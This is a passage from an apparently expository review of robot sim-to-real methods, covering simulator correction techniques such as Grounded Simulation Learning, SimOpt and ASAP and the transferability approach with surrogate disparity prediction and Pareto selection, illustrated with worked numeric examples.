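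The drawback is that two simulators can agree on a score for different reasons. Suppose that a simulator has only two possible faults. Its friction may be too high by f steps of 0.1, which makes gaits faster because the feet slip less. Its motors may be too weak by m steps of 10 per cent, which makes gaits slower. The simulated speed of three invented gaits then differs from the real speed, in cm per second, by

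steady trot: 4f − 2m

quick short steps: f − 4m

long hard pushes: 8f − m

Short steps depend mainly on fast motors, long pushes depend mainly on grip, and the trot is in between. The robot has run only the trot, at 20 cm per second, and two candidate simulators reproduce that speed exactly. Simulator P has the correct friction and motor strength. Simulator Q has friction one step too high and motors two steps too weak, so the errors cancel (4 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 0).

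| | Steady trot (cm/s) | Quick short steps (cm/s) | Long hard pushes (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 20 | 24 | 18 |
| Simulator P | 20 | 24 | 18 |
| Simulator Q | 20 | 17 | 24 |

The trot gives both simulators an error of zero, so selecting by error cannot favour P over Q. If Q is chosen, the next search selects long hard pushes, which reach 24 cm per second in simulation but 18 on the robot. It also discards the short steps, which are the fastest gait on the robot. A sensor recording of the trot could have shown immediately that Q was wrong, because Q's weak motors would make its simulated joints lag behind their target angles.

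The failed gait is still useful because it adds a second equation. A correct simulator has to satisfy both 4f − 2m = 0 and 8f − m = 0, which is possible only if f and m are both zero. The next correction therefore rejects Q, and the search after that ranks the short steps highest. A second trial with a slightly different trot would not have helped, because it would have given nearly the same equation as the first.

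Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar compared ten gaits at a time, which rules out many false matches. But ten scores are fewer than the twelve unknown parameters, and the ten best gaits from one search are likely to resemble one another. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. If every mass and motor strength doubled, and the slip constants changed to match, the simulated AIBO would move in almost the same way, and the choice of gait would not be affected. The harmful cases are those like Q, in which errors cancel only for the gaits already tried.

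The available evidence favours choosing gaits with high simulated scores for the physical trials, rather than more varied gaits. Klaus, Glette and Tørresen, in *A Comparison of Sampling Strategies for Parameter Estimation of a Robot Simulator*, compared six ways of choosing which controllers to run in reality when tuning a simulator for a walking task. The strategies that chose controllers with high simulated fitness did far better than the others. The example suggests that this is because the false peaks that mislead a search have high simulated scores by definition, so trials of high-scoring gaits reveal the errors that matter most. Gaits that the simulator underrates do not get a trial, and their scores improve only if the same parameters cause both overrating and underrating.

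Bongard and Lipson's damage tests, in which sensor readings succeeded where distances alone had failed, remain a warning against relying on the score.

### A swarm without an explicit comparison

In *The Distributed Co-Evolution of an On-Board Simulator and Controller*, O'Dowd, Studley and Winfield chose between simulators by comparing robots' real scores with each other rather than with simulated scores. They used ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, each with its own simulator on an added computer board. They reasoned that if one robot does better than its neighbours in reality, its controller probably evolved in a more accurate simulator. The other robots can therefore copy that simulator without anyone measuring its accuracy.

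The robots searched a round arena 120 cm across for seven virtual food items and brought them to a nest at the edge. They could not detect the nest from a distance, but a lamp could serve as a landmark. The lamp stood behind the nest in some runs and on the opposite side of the arena in others, and some runs had no lamp. A single number in each simulator selected one of these three layouts. A controller consisted of two numbers, the first for when the robot was carrying food and the second for when it was not. Each number determined whether the robot moved towards the light, moved away from it or searched at random.

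Each robot evolved a population of ten controllers in its own simulator and drove with the best one for 60 seconds. Its real fitness was

F = Σ (60 − t)

where t is the time in seconds at which it delivered each item, so early deliveries counted for more. During those 60 seconds, robots that came within 25 cm of each other exchanged their real fitness and the number that defined their simulator. At the end, each robot kept the simulator number with the highest real fitness among its own and those it had received, added a random change, and started again. The swarm as a whole was thus a population of ten evolving simulators.

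O'Dowd and colleagues ran each arrangement ten times for 50 minutes. When the lamp was behind the nest, the robots learned to carry food towards the light and collected it about twice as fast as in the other arrangements. The simulators in these runs settled around the boundary between the correct layout and the one with no lamp. When the arena had no lamp, most simulators correctly had none, but the robots still foraged no better than a control group that moved at random.

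With the lamp opposite the nest, the method picked the wrong simulator. The robots needed to carry food away from the light, but their simulators settled on the layout with no lamp. The robots still foraged significantly better than the control group, although the test treated 50 successive one-minute averages as separate samples, which probably overstates the evidence. O'Dowd and colleagues attribute the advantage to chance variation among the controllers. In a simulator without a lamp, a controller's response to light doesn't affect its score, so all three responses persist. Some robots then happened to move away from the real lamp and did well, and their success counted in favour of a simulator that had no lamp. This is a more severe case of the ambiguity of a single score. Back to Reality would at least have checked whether the simulator predicted how much food the robot collected.

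O'Dowd and colleagues suggest that a lamp opposite the nest is a weak guide because many directions lead away from a light and only one leads towards it. An earlier experiment by O'Dowd, Winfield and Studley, reported in *The Distributed Co-Evolution of an Embodied Simulator and Controller*, casts doubt on this as a full explanation. They also tested fixed controllers designed for each layout. The one that carried food away from the lamp did exceptionally well, while the evolving swarm in the same arena did only slightly better than robots with no lamp. The light was evidently a good enough guide, but the swarm failed to discover how to use it.

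In the earlier experiment, the swarm was also slow to respond to change. When the experimenters moved the lamp halfway through a 60-minute run, the simulators kept their previous layout for about seven minutes. When the move was from the far side to the nest, robots that still carried food away from the light gathered at the wrong end of the arena. The successful robots were at the other end, too far away to pass on their better simulators until random wandering brought the two groups together.

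## Alternating simulator correction and controller search on later robots

Back to Reality compared simulated gaits with real ones only by their final scores. Later methods returned to using recordings of the movement itself, and some no longer tried to identify the physical cause of an error. *Humanoid Robots Learning to Walk Faster* (Farchy, Barrett and colleagues, 2013) introduced Grounded Simulation Learning, which leaves the simulator's masses and friction unchanged and alters the commands before they reach the simulated joints.

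### Grounded Simulation Learning on the Nao

The robot was the Nao, a humanoid used in robot football that is a little over half a metre tall. Farchy and colleagues searched for better values of 17 parameters of its walk engine, the program that converts a requested speed into joint angles. These included the length of a step cycle and the swing of the lifted leg. They measured fitness on the robot as its speed over about 238 cm, averaged over five walks.

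The simulator had no friction in the joints and hardly limited their torque, so a search favoured walks that moved the legs faster than the real motors could. It also had box-shaped feet and a smooth floor, while the real Nao had curved feet and walked on carpet. Grounded Simulation Learning corrects only the joints, in rounds of four steps:

1. The robot walks with the current parameters and records its joint angles, centre of mass and joint commands. Ten minutes of walking produced about 12,000 data points. A regression program learns from them to predict the angles that the real leg joints will reach one frame (20 milliseconds) later.
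2. An evolutionary algorithm searches for faster walks in simulation, using the predictions to alter the simulated robot's commands.
3. The most promising walks run on the robot.
4. A human expert decides which walks to develop further and which parameters the next search may change.

The altered command is a mixture:

command = 0.7 × requested angle + 0.3 × predicted angle

If the walk engine requests a knee angle of 40 degrees and the model predicts that the real knee would reach only 30, the simulated knee receives 37. Using the prediction alone often made the simulated robot fall, because the predictions jittered from frame to frame. Farchy and colleagues also tried a second model, which worked out the command that would bring each simulated joint to its predicted angle. This brought the joints within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the predictions in nine frames out of ten, but it made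 the simulator a worse guide to walking, because the jitter made the simulated robot fall more often than the real one.

The search also had to stay near walks the robot had already managed. It began from a tested set of parameters, and the experimenters took candidates from its first ten generations. Even these candidates often unbalanced the robot. The expert traced the problem to seven parameters and froze them. They used the inertial sensors, which the simulator modelled poorly. Much like a penalty, freezing them kept the search away from a fault in the simulator without correcting it. The expert also made the search vary the leg's swing more widely, because longer swings seemed to increase speed.

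With the step size limited to 67 per cent of its maximum, the original walk reached 11.9 cm per second. A first attempt, which scored simulated walks on an obstacle course, reached 13.2 before the walks became unstable. A second attempt scored straight walking and reached 14.6 after two rounds. By then the gait had changed so much that the joint model no longer described it well. After the experimenters refitted the model to new data, the speed rose to 15.9, though the robot sometimes fell. The fourth round produced a walk that reached 15.6 without falls in the tests. At full step size, this walk reached 17.1 cm per second, 26.7 per cent faster than the original's 13.5.

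In the first round, the experimenters searched both with and without the altered commands. Several walks improved with them, while no walk from the uncorrected simulator was consistently stable on the robot. But nobody repeated the later rounds without the expert, so it is unclear how much the expert's choices contributed to the gain. The method also used many more physical trials than Bongard's self-modelling robot, which used 16 actions. Testing one or two walks from each of ten generations, five times each, takes 50 to 100 trials.

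### Fitting the simulator before the search

An experimenter could avoid correcting the simulator every time the gait changes by fitting it at the start to so many movements that it stays valid for later gaits. Laue and Hebbel tried this in *Automatic Parameter Optimization for a Dynamic Robot Simulation*, using 60 recorded walks of an AIBO, including poor ones with a lot of stumbling and sliding.

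An evolutionary algorithm fitted 38 numbers, of which 30 described the motors, six described friction, and two kept the simulation mathematically stable. Because so many numbers are hard to fit at once, Laue and Hebbel worked in stages. They first measured the motors' maximum speeds by recording the legs swinging in the air, away from the floor's influence. They then estimated the motors' torques from walking and football movements. Finally, the algorithm adjusted 32 of the numbers together until the simulated robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds matched those of 40 walks. They checked the result on the other 20 walks.

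The table gives the standard deviation of the error in forward speed, in mm per second.

| | Before fitting | After free-leg stage | After torque stage | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 walks used for fitting | 145 | 92 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 other walks | 273 | 54 | 73 | 56 |

The final stage more than halved the forward-speed error for the walks it used, but for the other walks that error stayed about the same as after the free-leg stage. Sideways and turning errors for those other walks continued to improve. Nearly all the reduction in forward-speed error that carried over to new walks therefore came from measuring the motors in isolation. The worst forward-speed error among the 20 walks fell from 1,227 to 183 mm per second, which is still large for a robot whose fastest recorded walk was about 480 mm per second.

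Laue and Hebbel traced the worst remaining errors to friction. The AIBO mostly walks on plastic elbow covers, which slide, but some backward walks use the rubber caps on its feet, which grip. Their simulator used the same friction for the whole robot, so it could not represent both materials. They did not evolve gaits in the fitted simulator, so the experiment measured the simulator's accuracy but not whether gaits evolved in it would transfer to the real robot.

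### Fitting a range of simulators

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) presents SimOpt, a method that fits a range of simulators to robot data and needs no expert to guide each round. SimOpt represents the uncertain simulator parameters with a normal distribution. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller by trial and error to increase a reward, trains one controller on simulators drawn from this distribution. The controller runs three times on the robot, and then in 9,600 simulators with different sampled parameters. SimOpt shifts the distribution towards the parameters that best reproduce the robot's observations, and training resumes on the new distribution.

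The update chooses a new distribution p_new that minimises

the average of D(ξ) over simulators ξ drawn from p_new, subject to KL(p_new ‖ p_old) ≤ ε

D(ξ) is the difference between the observations in simulator ξ and those on the robot. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and ε is its upper limit. The limit is needed because the controller that collected the data was trained on the old distribution. In a very different simulator, it might behave so differently that the comparison would be of little use.

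In one task, a robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole tilted at 45 degrees. The first controller missed the hole. After one update the peg came much closer, and after two updates, based on six physical trials, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. A second robot had to open a drawer. Its first controller pushed too hard on the handle with one finger, which forced the gripper open. After one update, based on three trials, it opened the drawer in all 20 attempts. The method needed few physical trials but a lot of computing, which ran on a cluster of 64 graphics processors.

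On the robots, Chebotar and colleagues compared the updated controllers only with the earlier ones, whose failures they describe without giving success rates. They made their comparison with ordinary domain randomisation only in simulation. In a related simulated experiment, a larger initial error took more rounds to correct. The loop needed three rounds to learn to open the drawer when the cabinet was 15 cm from its expected position, and five when it was 22 cm away.

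In the peg task, it was enough for a camera to track the peg without tracking the bend of the rope. The error measure weighted each coordinate of the peg's position 20 times as heavily as a joint angle. Several combinations of parameters could still produce the same movement. Chebotar and colleagues observed, for example, that more damping could offset too much compliance in the joints. In the fitted average, the peg was also 9 per cent smaller and the box 17 per cent larger than at the start. If the starting sizes came from measurements of the real objects, these changes must have compensated for some other error.

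### Learning a correction to a humanoid's actions

SimOpt can only choose among simulators that its parameters can describe. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) returned to altering the simulated robot's actions, but trained a neural network to find the alteration. The robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid 1.35 m tall with 23 controlled joints, imitated kicks, jumps and athletes' celebrations from videos.

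Controllers first learn the movements in simulation and perform them on the robot, while a motion-capture system records its position. The program then replays the recorded actions in the simulator, where the robot usually drifts away from the recorded path. Reinforcement learning trains a network to add a correction Δ to each action so that the next simulated state comes closer to the recorded one. The reward also favours small corrections. The corrected simulator is

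next state = f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a))

where s is the robot's current state, a is the controller's action and f_sim is the original simulator. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, a jump succeeds in simulation and fails on the robot. The network learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated jump fails as well. With the network fixed, the controller trains again in the corrected simulator and learns to cope with the weaker legs. It then runs on the robot without the correction, because the real motors already have that weakness.

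Gao and colleagues tried two ways of subtracting the correction from the controller's actions, which would have avoided the second round of training. Both produced larger tracking errors than the original controller. They explain that these methods account for only the next step and push the robot into states that the training data did not cover.

During data collection, the movements overheated the motors and two G1s broke. Tests in simulation suggested that a correction for all 23 joints would need more than 400 recorded clips. The experimenters therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, whose linkage the simulator modelled badly, and used 100 clips.

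On the real robot, the average error in body position during a kick fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm. For a celebration that was not in the training data, it fell from 159 to 112 mm. The only baseline was the controller before correction. Gao and colleagues compared ASAP with other kinds of correction by training in one simulator and treating a second as the real world. In one of these tests, they replayed recorded actions for a second and measured the position error:

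| Correction | Error after 0.25 s (mm) | Error after 1 s (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 80.8 |
| Fitted masses, balance and joint constants | 19.4 | 77.6 |
| Learned correction to the predicted state | 24.4 | 68.1 |
| Learned correction to the actions (ASAP) | 19.9 | 37.9 |

Fitting parameters barely helped, and ASAP's advantage appeared only as errors accumulated. The comparison was slightly unfair to parameter fitting, which searched a limited set of values and left out friction. It also used a version of ASAP that corrected all 23 joints, which was never done on the real robot. More accurate replay did not always produce better controllers. Training the correction on 1.5-second stretches gave the most accurate replay, but training it on one-second stretches gave the best controllers.

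### Choosing informative movements for legged robots

ASAP recorded the movements its controllers were meant to perform. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) instead chose movements for what they would reveal about the simulator, in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*. Their method, SPI-Active, estimates the mass, balance and inertia of a robot's body and the behaviour of its motors. Most tests used the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, carrying an extra 4.7 kg, about a third of its weight.

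In the first stage, the robot performs movements the experimenters chose by hand. The program divides the recordings into clips of up to two seconds, places the simulated robot in the recorded state at the start of each clip, and searches for simulator parameters that reproduce the rest of the clip. Very short clips miss slow effects, and in long ones the simulation diverges from the recording, as Bongard and Lipson had found with walking robots. Clips of varied length worked best.

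The second stage uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the predicted movement responds to a change in the parameters. If f is the predicted next state, θ the list of parameters and σ² the variance of the noise, the information in a recording is approximately

F = (1/σ²) × Σₜ (∂f/∂θ)(∂f/∂θ)ᵀ

A parameter that hardly affects the movement contributes little to F, and noise can then hide its true value. The inverse of F sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate of the parameters. SPI-Active therefore chooses movements that minimise the sum of the diagonal entries of F⁻¹. It does this by varying the commands to an existing walking controller, such as speed, body tilt and type of gait, and it penalises commands that would make the robot fall.

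Selection by disagreement uses tests that distinguish between several candidate simulators, whereas Fisher information can be calculated from one simulator's sensitivity to small changes in its parameters. Needing only one simulator is convenient when there are dozens of continuous parameters, but the calculation covers only those already in the simulator, so it cannot identify a test that would reveal a missing one.

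The next table gives the error on the real Go2, with the error from the uncorrected simulator set to 1.

| Task | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Following a commanded velocity | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Following a commanded tilt | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The first stage hardly improved the tilt task, probably because that stage's movements involved too little tilting. The second stage improved every task, but it also added data. To check whether the choice of commands mattered, Sobanbabu and colleagues collected second-stage data with random commands and tested the result on the forward jump. The chosen commands gave a smaller error in jump distance, 3.6 cm. The researchers did not run this comparison for the other tasks. On a humanoid they tried only the first stage, which reduced the error by 13 per cent.

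### Wrong parameters and missing physics

Mouret and colleagues object to correcting the simulator on the grounds that tuning is unlikely to make up for missing physics. Their objection depends on a distinction between simulated dynamics that have the wrong parameters and dynamics that lack a mechanism, which *Physical AI* (2026) also draws. Aljalbout and colleagues give motor heating as an example of an effect that simulators commonly leave out.

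The Go2's motors show what can happen when someone tunes a parameter to make up for a missing mechanism. A real motor delivers almost all the torque requested of it at low levels, but falls increasingly short as the request approaches its limit. Many simulators deliver the full amount up to a fixed limit. Sobanbabu and colleagues added the missing effect with the curve

delivered torque = κ × tanh(requested torque / κ)

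where κ sets how soon the motor begins to fall short. Suppose that a real motor follows this curve with κ = 25, and that an experimenter knows only how it behaves in a hard jump. Multiplying all simulated torques by 0.83 would then match the jump:

| Requested torque (N m) | Real motor | Uncorrected simulator | Simulator scaled by 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
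| 20 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 16.6 |

The scaled simulator is exact at 20 newton metres but less accurate than the uncorrected one at 5 and 10. On the real Go2, simple scaling increased the error by 30 per cent in the forward jump and 54 per cent in the turning jump. One curve shared by all the motors reduced the error by 26 per cent in the forward jump but increased it by 17 per cent in the turning jump. Separate curves for the hip, thigh and calf motors reduced the error by 45 per cent in the forward jump and 24 per cent in the turning jump. A mechanism missing from the simulator can therefore be added, but here the researchers already knew roughly what form it took.

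Collins, Brown and colleagues (2020) measured how closely tuning alone can make a simulator match a real robot in *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning*. They used recordings of a robot arm doing ten simple tasks. In two of them the arm only moved, and in the other eight it also moved an object without grasping it. An evolutionary algorithm tuned either 31 or 57 parameters in each of five physics engines, the programs that calculate forces and movement. The error was the average distance between the real and simulated wrist, plus the distance between the object's real and simulated final positions.

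For each task, the best engine after tuning had between 14 and 91 per cent less error than the best engine with default settings. The two smallest reductions, 14 and 32 per cent, were for the tasks without an object. When all ten tasks shared one group of settings, tuning reduced the best total error from 2.30 to 1.74, or by about a quarter. Choosing the best engine and settings separately for each task gives a total of 0.61. These figures come from the same recordings that Collins and colleagues used for tuning, so errors on new movements could be larger.

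Some of the error that remained with shared settings may be due to the search and not to missing physics, because adding parameters gives a simulator more ways to match reality but also makes the right values harder to find. The 57 parameters included all of the 31, so a perfect search would have done at least as well with 57. But the best total with 57 was 1.77, slightly worse than with 31, and on two tasks the best error was several times larger.

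Bongard's boulder-field experiment suggested, in answer to the objection, that a model has to be right only about the actions it will be used to judge. Aljalbout and colleagues likewise conclude that transfer does not require an exact copy of the real world. The Go2 results support this view. The robot's fitted simulator accounted for only 2.44 kg of the 4.7 kg load and greatly overestimated two of the body's moments of inertia, yet controllers trained in it transferred better. Collins and colleagues obtained much lower errors by tuning for each task separately, which also fits this view.

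Nobody knows in advance which parts of the physics a controller will use, because the search keeps finding new controllers. A single friction value was adequate for the AIBO until a walk used its rubber caps, and the Nao's joint model was adequate until the gait changed. A partly wrong simulator is therefore most trustworthy for controllers similar to those the robot has already tried. Grounded Simulation Learning and SimOpt both depend on this, since they limit how much each round can change before running the robot again. If the simulator lacks an important mechanism, repeated corrections may still lead to a good controller, but each correction may hold only for a small range of movements, so more physical trials are needed.

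## Penalising controllers whose real behaviour the simulator predicts badly

Grounded Simulation Learning and SimOpt keep each new search close to controllers that the robot has already tried, because a corrected simulator may be wrong about controllers it hasn't tried. The transferability approach deals with the same problem without correcting the simulator. It uses a few physical trials to predict how much every other controller's real behaviour will differ from its simulated behaviour, and the search favours controllers with a small predicted difference.

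Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, hypothesise that the reality gap reflects a conflict between how efficient a controller is in simulation and how well it transfers. Their algorithm therefore gives every controller three scores:

- its fitness in simulation
- its predicted disparity, where lower is better
- how much its simulated behaviour differs from that of the controllers already tried on the robot, where higher is better

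The method needs a simulator that is accurate for at least some good controllers. Mouret and colleagues, the same three researchers, call this assumption fundamental in a shorter account. The method then has to learn where the simulator is accurate and search there for a good controller.

### Measuring disparity

For their four-legged robot, Mouret and colleagues compared the path of the robot's centre in reality with its path in simulation:

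D(c) = Σₜ ‖p_robot(t) − p_sim(t)‖²

Here p_robot(t) and p_sim(t) are the three-dimensional positions of the centre at time step t when controller c drives the real and the simulated robot, respectively. The double bars mean the straight-line distance between them. Squaring this distance gives large errors more weight, so one time step when the paths are 20 cm apart adds as much as 16 time steps when they are 5 cm apart.

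The formula adds up the squared distances between the two paths without dividing by the number of time steps. If the paths stay 5 cm apart throughout, 100 recorded positions give a disparity of 0.25 square metres, and 200 positions give 0.5. Runs with the same number of positions can still be compared, because their disparities are all scaled by the same factor. But if an experimenter stops a trial early because the robot has fallen, the short recording may give a lower disparity than a complete run of a better gait. Disparities also cannot be compared between experiments that recorded positions at different rates.

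Other measures of the mismatch include differences in the distance covered, the joint angles at each moment, or the times at which the feet touch the ground. These measures can disagree. If a real gait covers the predicted one metre but veers 10 degrees off course, the error in distance is zero, but the path ends about 17 cm from where the simulated one does. Using the path measure would penalise this gait even if the task only required distance.

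Mouret and colleagues could check how much the choice of disparity measure mattered on their own robot, because they had already run thousands of its gaits in both reality and simulation. They mapped the disparity once by distance covered and once by path. On both maps, the disparity was high at the false peak most likely to mislead a search, and low across much of another region with high simulated fitness. For that robot, either measure would have steered the search away from that false peak. They add that the best measure depends heavily on the task and the simulator, so the experimenter still has to judge which one to use.

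### Predicting disparity from a few trials

Prediction is difficult when the surrogate model takes the obvious input, the list of numbers that defines each controller. A small change in one connection strength can turn a walk into a fall, and two very different networks can produce the same walk. Evolved neural networks can also differ in size, which makes their numbers awkward to compare one by one.

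The transferability approach can instead use a few behavioural features of the simulated run, which need no further simulation. For the four-legged robot, these were the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. Mouret and colleagues note that some simulated robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and that the height of the body is enough to identify these gaits as ones that will not transfer.

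The program calculates a behavioural distance b between any two controllers from their features. The features need comparable scales, since a heading in degrees could otherwise outweigh a body height in metres. The surrogate model then predicts the disparity of an untried controller c as a weighted average of the measured disparities:

D̂(c) = Σᵢ [D(cᵢ) / b(c, cᵢ)²] / Σᵢ [1 / b(c, cᵢ)²]

The sums run over the controllers cᵢ that the robot has already tried. This technique is called inverse distance weighting. Because the formula squares the distance, a tested controller twice as far away has a quarter of the weight.

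Suppose the robot has tried three gaits, with disparities of 0.05, 0.40 and 2.0, and the search has produced two new candidates, A and B.

| Tested gait | Measured disparity | Distance from A | Weight for A | Distance from B | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 25 | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 | 100 |

The predictions are

A: (100 × 0.05 + 25 × 0.40 + 4 × 2.0) / 129 ≈ 0.18

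B: (4 × 0.05 + 6.25 × 0.40 + 100 × 2.0) / 110.25 ≈ 1.84

A behaves much like a gait that transferred well, and B like one that transferred badly.

A prediction of this kind always lies between the smallest and largest measured disparities, because it is an average whose weights are all positive and are divided by their total so that they add up to one. For the three tested gaits, the prediction therefore cannot fall below 0.05 or rise above 2.0.

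Because of this limit, every candidate gets the same prediction after a single trial, so predicted disparity does not yet influence the search. If the first few trials all go badly, with disparities between 1.5 and 2.0, even a gait that would transfer perfectly gets a prediction of at least 1.5. The surrogate model cannot identify a good region until the robot has tried a controller in it.

When a candidate's distances to the tested controllers are all large and similar, the weights even out and the prediction approaches the plain average, which is 0.82 in the example. A gait close to several tested ones could get the same prediction because those neighbours had disparities of about 0.82. The formula gives no measure of uncertainty to distinguish the two cases. Kriging, a statistical form of interpolation, does provide one, but Mouret and colleagues found inverse distance weighting simple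 and good enough, and they note that any other regression method could replace it. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) describes the surrogate more generally, as a regression model that predicts a solution's transferability from its descriptors.

### Why the surrogate does not predict fitness

Mouret and colleagues use the physical trials to predict disparity, although predicting real fitness directly may seem simpler because that is what the experimenter wants to know. One of their two reasons is that a model of real fitness built from a few trials would be imperfect, so a search that relied on it would run into a reality gap of its own. But a model of disparity built from the same trials is imperfect too, and a search can also exploit its errors by finding gaits whose disparity the model underestimates.

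Their second reason is stronger. To predict how far a robot will walk, a model has to capture much of the physics of walking, which it can hardly learn from a few trials. A much simpler rule may be enough to predict when the simulator will be wrong. If fast leg movements transfer badly, for instance, a threshold on gait frequency would exclude most of the controllers that transfer badly. The simulator still provides the detailed physics, and the surrogate model only has to indicate where the simulator is unreliable.

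A related method shows that predicting performance directly can also work. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues (2011) wanted controllers that would cope with new conditions, such as a different starting position or a larger room. They scored every controller in a few conditions and only occasionally ran one in a larger set. The same inverse-distance formula then predicted how well the others would perform across the larger set. In two simulated tasks, navigating a T-shaped maze and collecting balls in an arena, the method produced controllers that generalised better than the rival methods' controllers, and it needed between a third and a half as many evaluations. But both sets of conditions used the same simulated physics, so the method did not have to predict the effect of forces missing from the simulator, which is where Mouret and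 colleagues expect a model of fitness to predict badly.

### One generation of the search

The formula needs at least one measured disparity, so one controller has to run on the robot before the search can use it. Each generation then has four steps:

1. Every controller in the population runs in the simulator, which gives its fitness and behavioural features.
2. The surrogate model predicts each controller's disparity. The program also calculates its diversity, which is the behavioural distance to the nearest controller already tried on the robot.
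3. If at least one controller is different enough from those already tried, one such controller runs on the robot. The program measures its disparity and adds the result to the surrogate model.
4. The evolutionary algorithm selects controllers by their fitness, predicted disparity and diversity, and makes the next generation from altered copies of them.

The diversity score is

div(c) = minᵢ b(c, cᵢ)

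A third candidate, C, lies at distances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 from the three tested gaits, so its predicted disparity is 0.64.

| Candidate | Simulated distance walked (cm) | Predicted disparity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| B | 140 | 1.84 | 0.1 |
| C | 60 | 0.64 | 0.6 |

C walks less far than A in simulation and has a higher predicted disparity, but it can still be kept for its high diversity. The disparity prediction is also weak, because the robot has tried nothing similar to C. If a trial requires a diversity of at least 0.3, C is the only candidate that qualifies.

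Suppose C runs on the robot and its disparity is only 0.10. For an altered copy of C that is 0.1 away from it and about as far as C from the other tested gaits, the trial lowers the predicted disparity from about 0.64 to 0.13, so the search can develop this kind of gait further. If the trial had given a disparity of 3.0, the copy's predicted disparity would have risen to about 2.9, and the search would have moved away from such gaits. In either case, predictions for candidates close to the older trials would change much less.

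### Choosing which controller to try

The rule allows at most one physical trial in each generation. Pinville and colleagues, who reused this step for their resource-intensive evaluations, describe the choice in two slightly different ways. In their diagram, the program picks at random among the controllers that are diverse enough, while in their text it takes a high-scoring controller as far as possible from those already tested. If the population contains nothing sufficiently new, the diagram's version runs no trial in that generation. This avoids wasting trials on near-copies, but the experimenter cannot know in advance how many trials the search will use.

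Mouret and colleagues instead used a fixed schedule. Every 20 generations, the robot ran the controller that differed most from the others. With 40 controllers and 200 generations, the search required about 8,000 simulations and about ten physical trials. A fixed schedule makes laboratory work easier to plan, but a trial may add little if the whole population has converged on one kind of gait.

They also considered running all the trials before the search began. That would have been simpler, but many of the trials would have tested gaits that no successful search would visit. During the search, selection moves the population towards high simulated fitness, so trials run then are concentrated on the kinds of gaits for which predictions will be needed. This fits with the comparison by Klaus, Glette and Tørresen, in which controllers with high simulated fitness were the most useful to run when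 tuning a simulator.

Choosing trials by their distance from earlier ones is cruder than choosing those on which models disagree, as Bongard, Zykov and Lipson did with their self-models. The distance rule needs no second model, but it ignores what a trial could change. A gait that makes the robot fall in an unusual way may be as far from the tested gaits as a promising new walk, even though knowing its disparity would be of little use.

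### A Pareto objective instead of a fixed penalty

The simplest way to combine fitness and predicted disparity would be to subtract a penalty:

score(c) = f_sim(c) − λ × D̂(c)

The penalty subtracts λ centimetres from a controller's simulated distance for each unit of disparity. The experimenter would have to choose λ before the search, without knowing how large the disparities will be or how much fitness must be sacrificed to get a transferable gait. The predicted disparities also change after each trial, so a value of λ that worked well early in the search might not work well at the end.

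Koos and colleagues keep the objectives separate and use a Pareto-based evolutionary algorithm. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The controllers that no other controller dominates form the Pareto front, the set of best available compromises. NSGA-II, the algorithm that Mouret and colleagues used, favours controllers on the front when it selects parents, and when it has to choose among those, it favours the ones in less crowded parts of the front. The population therefore keeps fast gaits that the simulator may predict badly as well as slower gaits that it predicts well.

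Adding a fourth gait, D, to the earlier candidates shows how this differs from a penalty. The table leaves out diversity and uses the predictions from before the trial of C.

| Gait | Simulated distance (cm) | Predicted disparity | Score with λ = 30 | Score with λ = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.18 | 74.6 | 71.9 |
| B | 140 | 1.84 | 84.8 | 57.2 |
| C | 60 | 0.64 | 40.8 | 31.2 |
| D | 100 | 0.90 | 73.0 | 59.5 |

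A dominates C, but A, B and D are all on the Pareto front, because each is better than each of the others on at least one objective. B scores highest with the smaller penalty, and A with the larger one. D cannot score highest with any fixed penalty, because it scores higher than A only if λ is below about 28 and higher than B only if λ is above about 43.

The gait that wins under any positive fixed penalty is on the Pareto front, because a gait that dominated it would have a higher score. The front can also contain gaits, such as D, that do not win under any fixed penalty, so varying λ may not recover the whole front.

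At the end of the search, Mouret and colleagues choose the controller with the highest simulated fitness among those that reach a minimum level of predicted transferability. In the example, a maximum disparity of 1.0 selects D and a maximum of 0.5 selects A. Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that this is maximising fitness under a constraint, and that other constrained optimisation methods could be used instead. A Pareto algorithm treats the constraint as soft, which is useful early in the search, when the predictions are based on two or three trials. A strict limit then could eliminate a gait that later trials would have shown to transfer well.

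If the whole front is kept, nearly motionless gaits can survive at one end of it and take up places in the population, because a robot that barely moves may be easy to simulate. Adding objectives makes this worse, because controllers then have more ways to avoid being dominated and selection becomes less effective. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues nevertheless combined predicted transfer with several other measures of walking in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, which applied the approach to the small humanoid robot DARwIn-OP.

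### Testing the design between two simulators

To check the surrogate model, researchers need the exact disparity of many controllers that the search never tried on the target. Measuring this on a real robot would take far too many trials, so Koos and colleagues tested their design choices with two simulators, using the second in place of the robot.

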